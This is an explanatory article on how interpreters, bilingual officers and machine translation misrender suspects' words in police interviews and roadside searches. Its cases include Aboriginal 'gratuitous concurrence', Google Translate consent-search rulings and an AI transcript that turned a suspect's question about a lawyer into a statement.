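Filipović describes the number of inadvertent confessions as significantly higher in the American data, four against one. Five confessions are too few to support a comparison. If they were distributed at random between two sets of 50 transcripts, a split at least as uneven as four to one would happen more than a third of the time. The American cases also involved more serious crimes on the whole, which Filipović acknowledges might have led to more aggressive questioning. The American suspects all spoke Spanish, while the British set included native speakers of English, Russian, Lithuanian, Polish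 and Portuguese, so any difference between the countries could be partly due to language.

The 11 cases in 100 files cannot be used to estimate how common inadvertent confessions are, because the police chose which files to release. The study is much better evidence that such confessions happen in both countries, and it shows in detail how. Filipović notes that before the study, researchers did not know whether they would find any in an ordinary collection of interviews.

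### Police officers as interpreters

UK police may use only registered professional interpreters in these interviews, but in the US a bilingual officer often interprets. In one of the American cases, an officer asked a suspect, "Tú pushastes a la muchacha?", putting a Spanish ending on the English verb "push". The suspect said, "Sí, le empujé las manos" ("Yes, I pushed her hands"). The officer asked again whether he had pushed her, got a plain "Sí", and told a colleague in English, "Yes, he did." The colleague spoke no Spanish and never learned that the suspect had said he pushed her hands, which can be a way of fending someone off.

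In another case, officers asked a suspect whether he had performed a sexual act on another man. He replied that the man had wanted it and that he had not done it himself. The officer interpreting said, "Yes, because he wanted to." This error is cruder than the one about the hands, because it turns a denial into an admission and would be wrong on any reading of the Spanish.

In *Juggling investigation and interpretation*, Filipovic and Abad Vergara (2018) studied an officer who questioned a suspect and interpreted at the same time. They argue that such officers are committed first to the investigation, which makes it difficult for them to interpret impartially. Constantly switching between the two jobs is also mentally exhausting, and officers, unlike professional interpreters, aren't trained for that pressure.

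The relative who translated "se me cayó" wasn't investigating the case, so a conflict of roles can't explain her choices. Her lack of training might explain "botaste", but it explains "dropped" less well, because a professional could easily have chosen the same word. Filipović recommends better interpreting but accepts that some problems would remain even with professional interpreters, because languages lack perfect equivalents.

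### Asking what the suspect meant

Filipović argues that if an English sentence leaves intent open, the interpreter should not decide what the speaker intended, and the officer has to ask. According to *Negotiating misunderstandings in police interviews*, British interviewers are meant to notice and resolve a suspect's ambiguous wording so that the record does not misrepresent the account.

In the only British confession among the 11, for example, a man suspected of stealing alcohol from a supermarket said, "I have no money, I was going to sell it." The officer later asked what he meant. He said that he had no money on him and was going to sell the drinks at a profit, which sounds like the same confession. His legal representative then explained that he normally bought goods and resold them, and that his English was "not brilliant". On this account, he had filled his cart before he realised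 that he couldn't pay.

Filipović credits both the officer's question and the lawyer with averting a confession. The lawyer probably deserves more credit, because the question alone only got the man to repeat himself. The lawyer's version might just be a good defence, and the exchange does not show which version is true. Still, because of the question, the police had two possible readings of the sentence on tape instead of one. Filipović lists the absence of lawyers among the reasons for the American cases.

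American officers sometimes ask again when an answer is unclear. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Filipović, 2022), a companion study of miscommunication, quotes an officer who asked a suspect whether he had stabbed a man with a screwdriver. The suspect said, "He tripped," which could mean that the man fell onto the screwdriver or that the suspect stabbed him as he fell. The officer kept asking until the suspect said that he had thrown the screwdriver at the man, meaning to hit him.

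### "It could have been me"

Google Translate made a similar mistake with the remark about a murder in Greta Esposito's CREST article. The speaker said "It could have been me", meaning the victim, but the Italian translation, "potrei essere stato io", means "I could have done it."

Word by word, the Italian is a fair translation, since *potrei* means "I could", *essere stato* means "have been" and *io* means "I". But "could have been" has two uses in English. It can describe something that might have happened but didn't, as when someone who missed a flight that crashed says "it could have been me". It can also express a guess about something that did happen, as in "it could have been the neighbour at the door". Italian uses different verb forms for these. Someone who had narrowly escaped would say something like "avrei potuto essere io" or "poteva succedere a me". "Potrei essere stato io"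 expresses a guess, and when people are talking about a murder, the obvious guess is about who committed it.

This error came up in a research test on transcripts, and no officer or court relied on the output. Esposito calls her findings preliminary. She describes Google Translate as a neural machine translation system trained specifically on bilingual data. It was therefore not one of the frontier language models of 2026, and her example is weak evidence of how often those models would make the same mistake.

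The relative's first error, "I dropped her", left out the grammatical sign in "se me cayó" that the fall was an accident. The phrase the software mistranslated, "It could have been me", has no such sign in its grammar, so the listener has to work out the meaning from the conversation and from the speaker's next words, "like the murder could have happened to me." Italian has no equally ambiguous phrase, so Google Translate had to choose one meaning, and it chose the wrong one.

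The relative's second error, turning "drop" into *botar*, is a closer match. There too, an English expression that left something open became a more definite one in the other language. The right meaning was available in both cases, since the relative had heard "se me cayó" moments earlier and the speaker in Esposito's transcript explained the remark in the same sentence.

Someone who reads only the translation has a better chance of catching the software's error because the rest of the Italian sentence makes the speaker the victim. That part also repeats the verb form for guessing, so read literally, the speaker is wondering whether they were the murder victim, which no living person would mean.

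"I dropped her on the steps" contains no such clue, because it is normal English and fits the context. At most, an alert officer could notice that it is unclear whether he dropped her on purpose and ask him.

Someone has to compare the English with the Spanish to catch the error. In *Interpreting meaning in police interviews*, Filipović and Hijazo-Gascón praise the Californian practice of producing bilingual transcripts and having an independent translator check them after the interview. This practice seems to have exposed the problem in the "se me cayó" case, since BBC Science Focus' *Translation errors in police interviews could send innocent people to jail* reports that a second bilingual person added the English versions of the interpreter's questions, including "Where did you throw her?" But the officer had already drawn a conclusion by then. In the UK, where transcripts are in English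 only, "se me cayó" would have survived only on the recording, and someone who knew Spanish would have had to listen to it.

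## Agreement and self-blame taken as admissions of guilt

A suspect who answers "yes" in a police interview can end up on record as agreeing with every detail in the question, even if they misunderstood it or only wanted to be polite. The content of the answer comes entirely from the question, which the officer chose. A statement such as "I dropped her on the steps" describes an event, so an officer who wonders about the wording can ask what happened.

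### What a "yes" can mean

Some people say "yes" to a question whether or not they agree with it or understand it. Linguists call this gratuitous concurrence. The Australian linguist Diana Eades (2016), in *Judicial understandings of Aboriginality and language use*, describes a strong tendency towards it among Aboriginal people in interviews. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Common difficulties facing Aboriginal witnesses* quotes her as saying that such a "yes" often means the speaker hopes to seem obliging, so that the other person will think well of them and the two will get along.

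An "um-hum" can mean "yes", or it can be a back-channel, which shows that the person is listening but doesn't answer the question. The two look identical in a transcript.

Negative questions cause a different problem, and not only in Italian, where "no" can mean "they came". In Japanese, *hai* usually means that the questioner has it right. Suppose an interpreter puts "Didn't you hit him?" into Japanese as a plain negative question, and the suspect answers "Hai", meaning "That's right, I didn't." If the interpreter then says "Yes", which is what a dictionary gives for *hai*, the officer hears a confession. (Japanese questions that press for agreement work more like English ones, so no simple rule for swapping "yes" and "no" would fix this.)

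The interpreter can prevent this misunderstanding by giving the answer as a full sentence, "No, I didn't hit him." The officer can prevent it by asking "Did you hit him?", as Greta Esposito advises interviewers in her CREST article.

### "Um-hum" as a confession

In one of the American interrogations that Filipović studied, an officer treated a suspect's "um-hum" as a confession to sexually assaulting a minor. Both men spoke Spanish, so they used no interpreter or software. The officer did 98% of the talking in the 100-page transcript. He presented himself as one of the suspect's own people, played down the offence and warned that things would go worse for the suspect if he didn't confess now.

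In the published extract, the officer tells the suspect to give his version in his own words and says he would like it to be at least 80 percent correct. The suspect says "um-hum". He says it again when the officer tells him that this isn't the crime of the year, and again when the officer says he used to be very wild himself. Then the officer says, "She provoked you and you had to react, right?" and the suspect again says "um-hum".

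The first "um-hum" follows an instruction, and the third follows a remark about the officer's own past, which the suspect had no way of confirming. Both must mean something like "I'm listening". The fourth sounds the same, but if it means "yes", he has admitted to the assault and supplied a motive. When the officer asked him at the end to confirm the confession, he hesitated, and the officer told him that he had already confessed.

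Filipović concludes that the suspect did not know he had confessed. His hesitation supports this, though a guilty man having second thoughts would hesitate too. The fourth "um-hum" is the hardest to dismiss because it followed a question ending in "right?", where an answer is expected. But the officer had no good reason to be sure the suspect was answering, and he could have found out by letting him talk.

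A British officer was more careful with a man who had allegedly carried a knife in public. He explained that this was an offence and asked whether the man understood. The man said "Mmm". The officer asked whether he had been aware of it, got another "Mmm", and said, "I suppose not." Filipović presents this as good practice, and it did protect the suspect. But the officer was guessing, though in the man's favour, and he could have asked what the man knew about the law on knives.

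A clear "yes" can also come from someone who hasn't understood the question. Another American officer, questioning a Spanish-speaking man in English, said that police had found the man's DNA on the victim and asked whether that was why he "thought about it and said you touched her". The man said yes, which appeared to confirm that he had touched her, that he had said so before and that the DNA had prompted him to say it. When the officer switched to Spanish a little later, the man said he hadn't understood any of it.

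### Aboriginal English and the Anunga guidelines

Many Aboriginal Australians speak English as their first language, often with grammar and vocabulary close to other Australians'. Eades studies the remaining differences in how they converse, including their use of silence. In many Western societies, a pause of more than about a second in an interview suggests that the speaker has nothing to say or is inventing an answer. In much Aboriginal conversation, silence is normal and useful. An officer who doesn't know this may interrupt the silence by suggesting an answer, and a speaker who tends towards gratuitous concurrence may then accept it.

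In *The case for Condren*, Eades (1993) analysed a police interview that had produced an alleged murder confession and found that the confession relied on a misreading of Aboriginal ways of asking and answering questions. Misunderstanding can also keep a true account from coming out. In *R v Kina* (1993), the Queensland Court of Appeal unanimously found a miscarriage of justice because an Aboriginal woman's own lawyers had never learned her story, so the jury that convicted her of murder never heard her defence. Eades reports that the judges blamed "cultural, psychological and personal factors" for the failure, and noted that none of the lawyers had any training in communicating with Aboriginal people.

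Australian judges had recognised the problem with "yes" much earlier. In *R v Anunga* (1976), Justice Forster of the Northern Territory wrote that most Aboriginal people are courteous and will answer white people's questions "in the way in which they think the questioner wants". According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Recognition through the Courts*, his guidelines for police require an interpreter if the suspect isn't fluent in English, and a "prisoner's friend" who sits in to support them. Police should take great care with the caution, the warning that a suspect need not say anything, and have the suspect explain it back, since a suspect may answer "yes" to "Do you understand?" without understanding. They should also avoid questions that suggest the answer they want, and keep looking for other evidence even after a confession.

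Those last two rules address gratuitous concurrence most directly, because they work even if nobody can tell what a particular "yes" meant. Police have not always followed the guidelines in spirit. Cooke's *Indigenous interpreting issues for courts* describes officers who use an interpreter for the caution and then continue in English. As late as 2021, a Queensland court considered the rules in the case of an 18-year-old Aboriginal murder suspect who spoke English as a second language. According to Queensland Judgments (2021), police had interviewed him without a support person and without telling his lawyer.

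### Gene Gibson

Joshua Warneke, 21, died of a head injury on a road outside Broome, Western Australia, in February 2010. Two years later detectives wanted to speak to Gene Gibson, a young man from Kiwirrkurra, a very remote desert community. His first language was Pintupi. *Report on Operation Aviemore* (2015), the state Corruption and Crime Commission's inquiry into the police investigation, found that Gibson spoke enough English for basic conversation but was unlikely to understand the idea of choosing whether to answer police questions.

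On 16 August 2012 two detectives interviewed him for nearly three hours as a witness, with no interpreter, no recording and no caution. He then became a suspect because of a remark that the Commission describes as showing he had had an opportunity to assault Warneke. *Miscarriage of Justice in Western Australia* (Tulich, Blagg and Hill-de Monchaux, 2017) reports the remark as a statement that he had hit Warneke with a vehicle. If he said that, it was probably untrue, because an expert had already ruled out a car. The detectives kept questioning him off camera and began recording only after he admitted an assault.

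They also brought in an older male relative as his "interview friend". The man translated at length, in a language neither detective understood, and pressed Gibson to answer. A lawyer spoke to Gibson by phone and told the police she had advised him not to take part, but they continued. One of the detectives later said the day "turned into a dog's breakfast". In Broome the next morning, a senior local detective advised redoing the interview with an interpreter. The officer in charge declined because the two detectives had told him Gibson's English was good enough.

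Justice Hall of the state's Supreme Court excluded the interviews in July 2014. He found that Gibson had not understood his right to silence and would have taken his relative's words as a direction to answer. He also saw a significant possibility that the answers were unreliable because Gibson had misunderstood the questions, could not express himself in English, or "gave false answers in order to appear agreeable". The judge did not have to decide which, because any one of these made the answers unsafe.

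Gibson then pleaded guilty to manslaughter anyway, and a judge sentenced him to seven and a half years. In April 2017 the Court of Appeal decided that it could not rely on his plea. The judges thought he might well have entered it without truly believing himself guilty, and that he probably had not properly understood the case against him, his lawyers' advice or what pleading guilty would mean. They also found that he had a "tendency for gratuitous concurrence", serious cognitive impairments and limited English. They acquitted him after he had spent nearly five years in prison. The appeal was about whether the plea was sound, not who killed Warneke.

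People made all of these errors, most of them before anyone had translated anything for the police. In June 2026, *Inquest into the Death of Joshua Timothy Warneke* (Fogliani, 2026) recommended that officers who interview Aboriginal people in remote communities be trained in the Anunga rules and use interpreters. That month, the head of the state's Aboriginal interpreting service told Ngaarda Media that police had used the service in only seven cases so far that year. The police say their policy already requires an interpreter for anyone who can't communicate effectively in English.

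### Grief and apology

Saying "I'm sorry" to a widow isn't admitting to killing her husband. A father who was on the phone when his son drowned may say "I killed him", meaning that he should have been watching. His neighbours would understand, but a detective who already suspects him might hear a confession. Someone who reads the sentence in a file, without the question he was answering or any sign of his grief, has even less to go on. California's Evidence Code addresses a version of this problem by stopping parties in civil cases from using expressions of sympathy after an accident as proof of liability, though it allows them to use statements of fault.

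Translation can make a polite remark sound more like an admission. Japanese speakers say *sumimasen* for "excuse me", "thank you" and "I'm sorry". If a suspect says it as an officer hands him a photograph of the victim, "I'm sorry" is a correct translation, but it sounds like remorse when he may only have been thanking the officer.

Police can build a confession around a suspect's distress, as in the case of a father in Filipović's American collection who was accused of repeatedly sexually assaulting his daughter. One officer questioned him in English while another interpreted. They described each offence and offered him a reason, saying he wasn't a monster and had done it because he loved her. He cried, asked them nine times to stop, and said things like he had been angry and lost control. Filipović takes these remarks as expressions of emotion, not accounts of what he did. That may be too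 generous, since "lost control" suggests that he did something. But the phrase leaves open what he did, and the officers already had a list of offences.

Near the end, the officers asked the suspect whether it was all true. "Sí," he said, crying. They asked again whether everything his daughter had said was true, and he said in Spanish that he didn't know, that maybe she had said more. The interpreting officer went further than the Spanish in the transcript, translating his answer as "I just answered what you wanted me to." The English-speaking officer replied, "Ok, so you answered all the questions," and the two agreed that they had a confession, even though he had just heard the suspect, as interpreted, take back his "yes."

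### Culture or pressure

The idea that Aboriginal people say "yes" to be polite is useful to a detective, but it is also a stereotype. Many Aboriginal people don't speak this way, and people of every background agree with police officers for other reasons. Filipović lists several from earlier research, including that a vulnerable suspect may think the officer wants a "yes" or may just want to leave the station. Forster's remark was about how Aboriginal people answer white people. He said he based it on his own observation and on evidence in numerous cases, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *The Need for Special Protection of Aboriginal Suspects*. So he mostly saw people facing police and courts, where he could not easily have separated custom from fear.

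Gibson's case also leaves unclear whether his answers reflected his Aboriginal background or his cognitive impairments. The Court of Appeal found that he was shy, compliant and likely to agree when he should have asked for an explanation, and it attributed these traits to a significant extent to his impairments. Someone with the same impairments and no Aboriginal background might have given the same answers.

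Eades argues that how people talk depends on who they grew up with and who they spend their time with, rather than on ancestry. She objects to courts that treat Aboriginal ways of speaking as a symptom of disadvantage, because poverty and alcohol have no inherent connection to how people use "yes" or silence. She also worries about judges deciding that someone is not Aboriginal enough for their way of speaking to be an issue, and notes that the judges in Kelvin Condren's 1987 appeal discussed racial fractions and skin colour.

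*R v Aubrey* (1995) shows how hard it is for a court to judge whether a confession is reliable. A 16-year-old boy from Cherbourg, Queensland's largest Aboriginal community, had punched a man outside a hotel, and the man died. Police interviewed the boy without the lawyer that their own rules required for people "under disability", a category that included many Aboriginal people. Two of the three judges dismissed his appeal against his manslaughter conviction. One of them, Justice Davies, found that the boy had no difficulty with English, partly because he had given "some quite long descriptive answers". The court's president, Tony Fitzgerald, dissented and would have excluded the confession, on the ground that confessions by Aboriginal people to white people in authority are unreliable.

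Eades replies that someone can have near-standard grammar and still follow Aboriginal conversational habits, which a judge can't assess from a transcript. She is right about grammar, but she only thinks it "quite likely" that this boy had those habits. His long answers count for more than she allows, because a suspect who describes a fight at length in his own words is doing more than agreeing, whatever his background. But they don't show that he understood his right to silence, which was one of the things a lawyer should have been there to explain.

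An article reproduced in the NSW Parliament's *Answers to questions on notice* (2014) proposes that judges explain the relevant language differences before Aboriginal witnesses give evidence. Telling jurors about gratuitous concurrence could stop them from misreading a defendant's "yes", but it could also lead them to discount a truthful "yes" from an Aboriginal witness for the prosecution. Eades responds that the need for a direction depends on how well the particular witness can move between Aboriginal and general Australian ways of speaking.

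Courts have recently paid more attention to the interview situation as well as the speaker. In 2022 the Federal Court of Australia recognised gratuitous concurrence in a civil case for the first time, in a suit by the financial regulator against Select AFSL. According to Dr Diana Eades of the University of New England, the ruling also recognised that features of an interview can lead people to give minimal answers that sound like agreement but aren't consent.

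### What an interpreter or a program can do

Better translation can fix a misread answer to a negative question, because the speaker meant something definite that English can express, but it can't fix gratuitous concurrence, because the speaker did say "yes" and "yes" is the right translation. An interpreter who said "no" would be inventing a denial. If she said "he's only being polite", she would be giving evidence about the suspect's state of mind, and could lead the police to dismiss a true confession.

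An interpreter can tell both sides that the answer may show politeness more than agreement, and leave the officer to ask again. Filipović recommends that officers probe apparent agreement at key points, since checking every answer would take too long, especially through an interpreter. In every British interview she studied, the officer had the suspect explain each of the three parts of the caution in their own words. The same method works for facts. "Tell me what happened with her" is a better test of the "um-hum" confession than "So you agree that she provoked you?", which would probably have produced another "um-hum". The method isn't foolproof, since the man suspected of stealing alcohol from a British supermarket answered an open question by repeating what had sounded like a confession.

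A translation or transcription program has the same limits as the interpreter, and usually can't flag a problem. At the least, it can keep the question next to the answer and write "um-hum" where the speaker said "um-hum". A summary that says "He accepted that she provoked him" turns a noise into a statement. It is much safer to write "The officer suggested that she had provoked him, and he said 'um-hum'". Deleting the sound would also be a mistake, because a reader couldn't see what the officer had taken for agreement.

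Software could also flag suspicious confessions without guessing anyone's culture. For each incriminating detail, it could check whether the suspect or the officer mentioned it first, and mark the details the suspect only agreed to. It would flag the "um-hum" interrogation throughout, but might not flag the boy in *Aubrey*. The check would treat a frightened English teenager and a Pintupi speaker alike. It would also flag some guilty people who say little, but a flag only means that an officer should ask another question.

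All of this requires a recording of what people said in their own language. Prosecution and defence both called witnesses to translate the Pintupi on the tape of Gibson's interview, and the judge learned from them that the older relative had been pressing him to answer. The only record of the first three hours was the detectives' own incomplete notes.

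## Requests and slang taken word for word in police questioning

During a traffic stop in Kansas in September 2017, a trooper questioned the driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, by typing into Google Translate. The patrol car's camera recorded what Cruz-Zamora said, but nobody kept a record of what the trooper typed or what appeared on the screen. Cruz-Zamora seemed to agree to a search of his car, and Judge Carlos Murguia later had to decide whether his "yes" counted as consent without knowing what the question had been. Murguia's 2018 order in *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas) sets out what the witnesses could reconstruct.

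### "Can I search the car?"

Trooper Ryan Wolting stopped the car at about three in the morning because its registration was suspended. Wolting spoke no Spanish and Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English, so Wolting translated on the laptop in his patrol car. Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen, sometimes aloud, and answered in Spanish or basic English. Wolting learned that the car belonged to Cruz-Zamora's girlfriend and that Cruz-Zamora was going to see an uncle in Kansas City. Wolting gave him a warning, said "Adios", and then called him back for more questions.

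After Cruz-Zamora mentioned having $7,700 in cash in the car, Wolting asked to search the car. Wolting testified that he typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car" and pointed two fingers at his own eyes and then at the car. He said Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah go" and told him not to steal the money. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

American police generally need a warrant to search, but they can search without one if the person consents. The prosecution then has to prove that the consent was voluntary. If it can't, the judge may suppress the evidence, which means keeping it out of the trial.

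According to the order, Google Translate turns "Can I search the car" into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" *Buscar* means to look for something, and when the same software translated the Spanish back into English, a check known as round-trip translation, it produced "Can I find the car". The software chose the wrong Spanish verb even though the English was unambiguous, since "search the car" means to look through it and "search for the car" means to try to find it.

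Johana Garcia, a professional interpreter who had transcribed and translated the recording, testified that a Spanish speaker wouldn't ask to search a car in those words, and that Cruz-Zamora would have had to guess what the question was. Sara Gardner, another professional interpreter, who reviewed the audio and video, testified that the Spanish was literally correct but was not the question Wolting meant to ask. She counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. At one point he apparently read back a question about his driving licence as "Do you have a driver for the license?"

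The transcript shows that Cruz-Zamora was confused just before he agreed. He said in Spanish that something was in front of the car "because I'm going to look for it", and then "¿Cómo?", which can mean "How?" or "What do you mean?" Officer Wolting asked in English whether he understood, and he said no. Wolting typed again, and Cruz-Zamora said, "Ah, okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." Judge Murguia could not tell whether Cruz-Zamora was consenting to a search or obeying what he took for a command, and ruled that the prosecution had not proved consent.

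Murguia's analysis doesn't mention one piece of contrary evidence. If Cruz-Zamora really told the trooper not to steal his money, he probably expected the trooper to go into the car, though that wouldn't prove he knew he could refuse.

The prosecution also argued that Wolting had reasonably trusted the software. Under the good-faith exception, a court can admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officer made a reasonable mistake, ordinarily by relying on someone else's error. Murguia rejected this argument. He thought an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask a driver's name or destination, but not to get permission for a search that would otherwise be illegal. Wolting had also admitted that a live interpreter would have been more reliable, though he hadn't known one was available.

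The trooper chose to rely on the software that made the translation error. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, in *"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches*, agrees that the good-faith exception shouldn't apply, arguing that everyone knows Google Translate gives only a rough translation. This argument gets weaker as the software improves. An officer whose force has issued cameras with built-in translation, as the Delaware State Police have done, could also more plausibly blame someone else for the mistake.

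### The same words, a different result

Four years earlier in Illinois, Trooper Dustin Weiss had asked a driver, "Puedo buscar su coche?", which has the same flaw. The driver, Pavel Leiva, was a Cuban who spoke only Spanish. He nodded and said "Sí", and the police found 65 fraudulent credit cards. Weiss had a translation app, but he testified that he had not used it for this phrase, which seems to have come from a printed sheet of Spanish questions. People made this error. (Prosecutors argued that the app would have given him the same wording.)

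Three language experts testified that the question, which used the verb *buscar*, meant "May I look for your car?" or something close to it. In *United States v. Leiva*, Judge Richard Mills (2014) accepted this and agreed that no context would change what *buscar* means, but he still ruled that Leiva had consented. The car stood 20 to 25 feet away, where both men could see it, so nobody would ask permission to look for it. Mills concluded that a driver in Leiva's position would most likely have taken the question as "May I look in your car?"

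Leiva's case is the reverse of a pragmatic misreading, because the words were wrong and the listener, on Mills's view, worked out the intended meaning anyway. People often do this when foreigners ask them for directions. But a person who doesn't understand a police officer's question may also just say yes, as Diana Eades's work on gratuitous concurrence shows. There is little evidence of which Leiva did, because nobody recorded the stop and he didn't contradict the trooper's account at the hearing. Mills also reasoned that Leiva, who had told his passengers to keep quiet, knew that a search was possible, but having a car full of forged cards also gave Leiva a good reason to refuse one.

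The appeals court upheld the ruling in *United States v. Leiva*. Judge Bauer (2016), writing for the court, noted that the consent was particularly important because Weiss had no other lawful ground for the search. The judges were only checking whether the finding was clearly wrong, so they might have reached a different one themselves.

### Wording

Judges can't settle these cases by finding the correct Spanish verb, partly because experts recommend verbs that other experts consider wrong. Leiva's experts said Weiss should have used *revisar* or *registrar*. In an earlier Kansas case, an interpreter with 28 years' experience testified that he had never heard anyone use *registrar* to mean "search", and that the right words were *buscar* and *esculcar*. Usage varies by country. *Registrar* is the normal legal term for a search in Spain, while many Mexicans would say *revisar* or *esculcar*.

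In that earlier case, the error was entirely the trooper's. He had taken a two-day Spanish course and asked a driver from Mexico, "Puedo Registro?", roughly "Can I registration?", and gestured to him to get out. The driver put his hand on the door handle and made gestures that the trooper took as an invitation to search. In *United States v. Jurado-Vallejo* (2003), Judge Robinson decided that the trooper had in effect asked for the vehicle's registration, and suppressed the evidence.

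Context supported the literal reading here but ruled it out in Leiva's case. The driver had handed over his licence and insurance papers, and the trooper hadn't yet asked for the registration, so that would have been the natural next request.

### What the driver did

In a 2017 Texas case, *United States v. Salas Antuna*, a trooper asked in English, "Can I look? Can I search?", and pointed to his eyes and then to the trunk. The driver opened the trunk. After finding nothing, the trooper got "¿Puedo buscar?" from Google Translate, repeated the gesture and asked twice. The driver said "si" both times, and the second search turned up methamphetamine. Grosdidier (2019), in *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way*, reports that the court found the consent valid. The court relied on an earlier ruling that any words suffice if a reasonable person would understand from them, in context,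 that the officer wants to examine the vehicle. It also applied the good-faith exception.

Murguia thought the English question and the opened trunk made this case different from Cruz-Zamora's. The gesture could not have distinguished the two, since Wolting said he had made the same one to Cruz-Zamora.

In July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that a driver's nod was valid consent to a search of his car. A Kentucky trooper had shown the driver, Javier Ceja-Torres, typed questions through Google Translate, and Ceja-Torres had answered them in English. His lawyers submitted screenshots in which the software translated "search" as the Spanish for "register". In *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres*, Judge Griffin (2025) wrote that there was no evidence this had happened at the roadside, and that a driver would have looked confused if an officer had asked to "register" his car. The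 trooper testified that, in his experience, it was obvious when Spanish speakers didn't understand a translation.

An officer who speaks no Spanish can notice when someone is puzzled, but not when someone is confident but has misunderstood. During a stop in Pennsylvania in February 2020, Corporal Mark Conrad spoke into Google Translate on his phone, which read the Spanish aloud to the driver, Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza. He told her he "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" She nodded and said "uh-huh", and he found a large package of fentanyl. She later testified that she thought he was saying he liked to check cars, and did not realise he meant to look inside hers.

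The Spanish she heard meant "I like to search the car to make sure that it is all right," according to an FBI linguist's translation. Conrad's request depended on the "would" and the final "okay?" The software dropped the "would" and applied the "okay" to the condition of the car, so nothing in the Spanish asked for her agreement. Her "uh-huh" may have been a back-channel, a natural way to show she was listening as a police officer described his habits.

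### What the prosecution could prove

In *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), Chief Judge Brann found no consent to the search. He declined to rely on the Spanish half of the transcript because the prosecution had not called the FBI linguist as a witness. The prosecution also offered no evidence that *registrar*, the verb the software seemed to have used, means "search". Brann wrote that the linguist's version would hurt the prosecution even if he accepted it, because an officer's statement that he likes to search is more coercive than a question.

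Brann also refused to assume that the translation was right just because the software usually works. Google Translate had already described a boyfriend who drove a truck as someone who "is a trailer", and had turned a question about whether police had stopped a woman into one about whether she would go by the police. Brann called it "a useful tool with an alarming capacity for miscommunication and error."

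The fentanyl stayed in evidence despite the ruling on consent. Brann found that Conrad had probable cause to search without permission, because Ramirez-Mendoza had shown him false identification and the car had several features that police associate with drug trafficking.

The judges accepted *buscar* in Leiva's and Salas Antuna's cases but not in Cruz-Zamora's. They considered whether the driver had understood and whether the prosecution had shown it. Leiva and Ceja-Torres lost partly because nothing on record showed them struggling to understand, and Cruz-Zamora won largely because the recording showed him struggling. This gives police an odd incentive not to record stops, since an officer is harder to contradict without a recording. But a saved copy of Wolting's typed questions and the Spanish on his screen might have helped the prosecution.

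In a second Pennsylvania case, the software's errors were obvious. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, a blog post by the interpreter rpstranslations (2026), recounts a 2018 stop in which Google Translate left out long stretches of what a Spanish-speaking driver said and rendered one answer partly as "see a bear for the girl the suitcase". The trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his car but did not use them, and an appeals court upheld the suppression of the evidence in 2021. Brann considers a signed form in the driver's own language the best evidence of consent, but he cites a Tennessee case in which the translated form contained so many mistakes that the judge found no consent.

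### Asking for a lawyer

American police must stop questioning a suspect in custody who asks for a lawyer. In *Davis v. United States* (1994), a sailor named Robert Davis had told naval investigators, "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer." They asked whether he was requesting one, he said no, and they continued the interview. The Supreme Court held that a suspect must ask clearly enough for a reasonable officer in the circumstances to understand the words as a request for a lawyer. If the remark is ambiguous, officers may continue without asking what the suspect meant, although the Court said that asking would often be good practice.

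The Court acknowledged that this rule could work against people who are frightened or not good with language, and it also works against people who are polite. "Maybe I should" can express real doubt, but it is also an ordinary way to make a request without sounding bossy. Under *Davis*, a hedge can decide whether the police must end an interview, even if the suspect added it only out of courtesy. Courts apply the rule strictly. In one decision, the Michigan Court of Appeals (2025) reasoned that a suspect's suggestion that a lawyer might be a comfort was too unclear to count.

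Translating such requests word for word could make them even easier to misread. A Spanish speaker can politely ask for a lawyer by saying "Quería un abogado", with the same verb form they might use to order a coffee. The phrase literally means "I wanted a lawyer", and an English-speaking officer who heard that translation might think the suspect had changed his mind.

The best-known dispute over such a request involved no translation. In 2015 New Orleans detectives questioned Warren Demesme about allegations of sexual assault. He said that if they thought he had done it, which he denied, "why don't you just give me a lawyer dog". In October 2017 the Louisiana Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal. Justice Scott Crichton agreed and wrote separately that an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog" did not amount to asking for a lawyer.

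Crichton, a human judge, misread Demesme's request for a lawyer. Many people mocked his opinion for seeming to suggest that Demesme wanted a lawyer who was a dog. "Dog", or "dawg", is a slang form of address, like "man" or "mate", and a comma before it makes the sentence clear. Crichton may instead have relied on the rest of the remark, since Demesme began with "if" and phrased his request as a question, but these aren't good reasons either. The detectives were questioning Demesme because they suspected him, so his condition was met, and "Why don't you just give me…?" is a common way of demanding something.

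In a Michigan case decided on June 15, 2026, an AI-generated transcript turned a suspect's question about a lawyer into a statement. The defendant, Smith, was charged with sexually exploiting children and possessing child pornography, and he wanted the court to exclude what he had told two detectives in an interview. According to eDiscovery Today's *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (2026), the transcript supplied by the prosecution quoted Smith as saying, "But I need to have an attorney here." Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and found that Smith had asked, "Do I need to have an attorney here?"

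The system got one word wrong, writing "But" where Smith had said "Do". The resulting sentence was plausible, as with some of the errors in the study by Harrington and colleagues, but it turned Smith's question into a statement of need. Under *Davis*, that statement would have been much more likely to count as a request for a lawyer, so the mistake would have helped the suspect, unlike most of the errors in earlier cases. No court reporter had checked the transcript, which the prosecution had supplied only to make the audio easier to follow. Berg ruled that Smith had never clearly asked for a lawyer and allowed his statements as evidence.

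In *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel*, the legal commentator Joe Patrice (2026) thinks that the AI reached the right answer by accident and that the bigger mistake is how hard courts have made it to claim the right to counsel. Patrice has a point about the law, since someone who asks the police whether he needs a lawyer quite likely wants one. But that person may only want to know the answer, and his intent should not be settled by a transcript. A detective could find out by telling him that he can have a lawyer and asking whether he wants one.

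Police can also mistranslate the offer of a lawyer. A detective in Oregon told Jeronimo Botello-Rosales in Spanish that he could have an attorney who was *libre*, which means "free" in the sense of being at liberty. The word for "free of charge" is *gratis*, the Latin Times explains. A suspect who hears *libre* might reasonably conclude that he would have to pay for the lawyer. A federal appeals court reversed Botello-Rosales's guilty plea, Courthouse News reported in *You Have the Right to More Coherent Spanglish*. The detective's error resembled the software's error with "search", since both chose a Spanish word that fits the English one in a different context.

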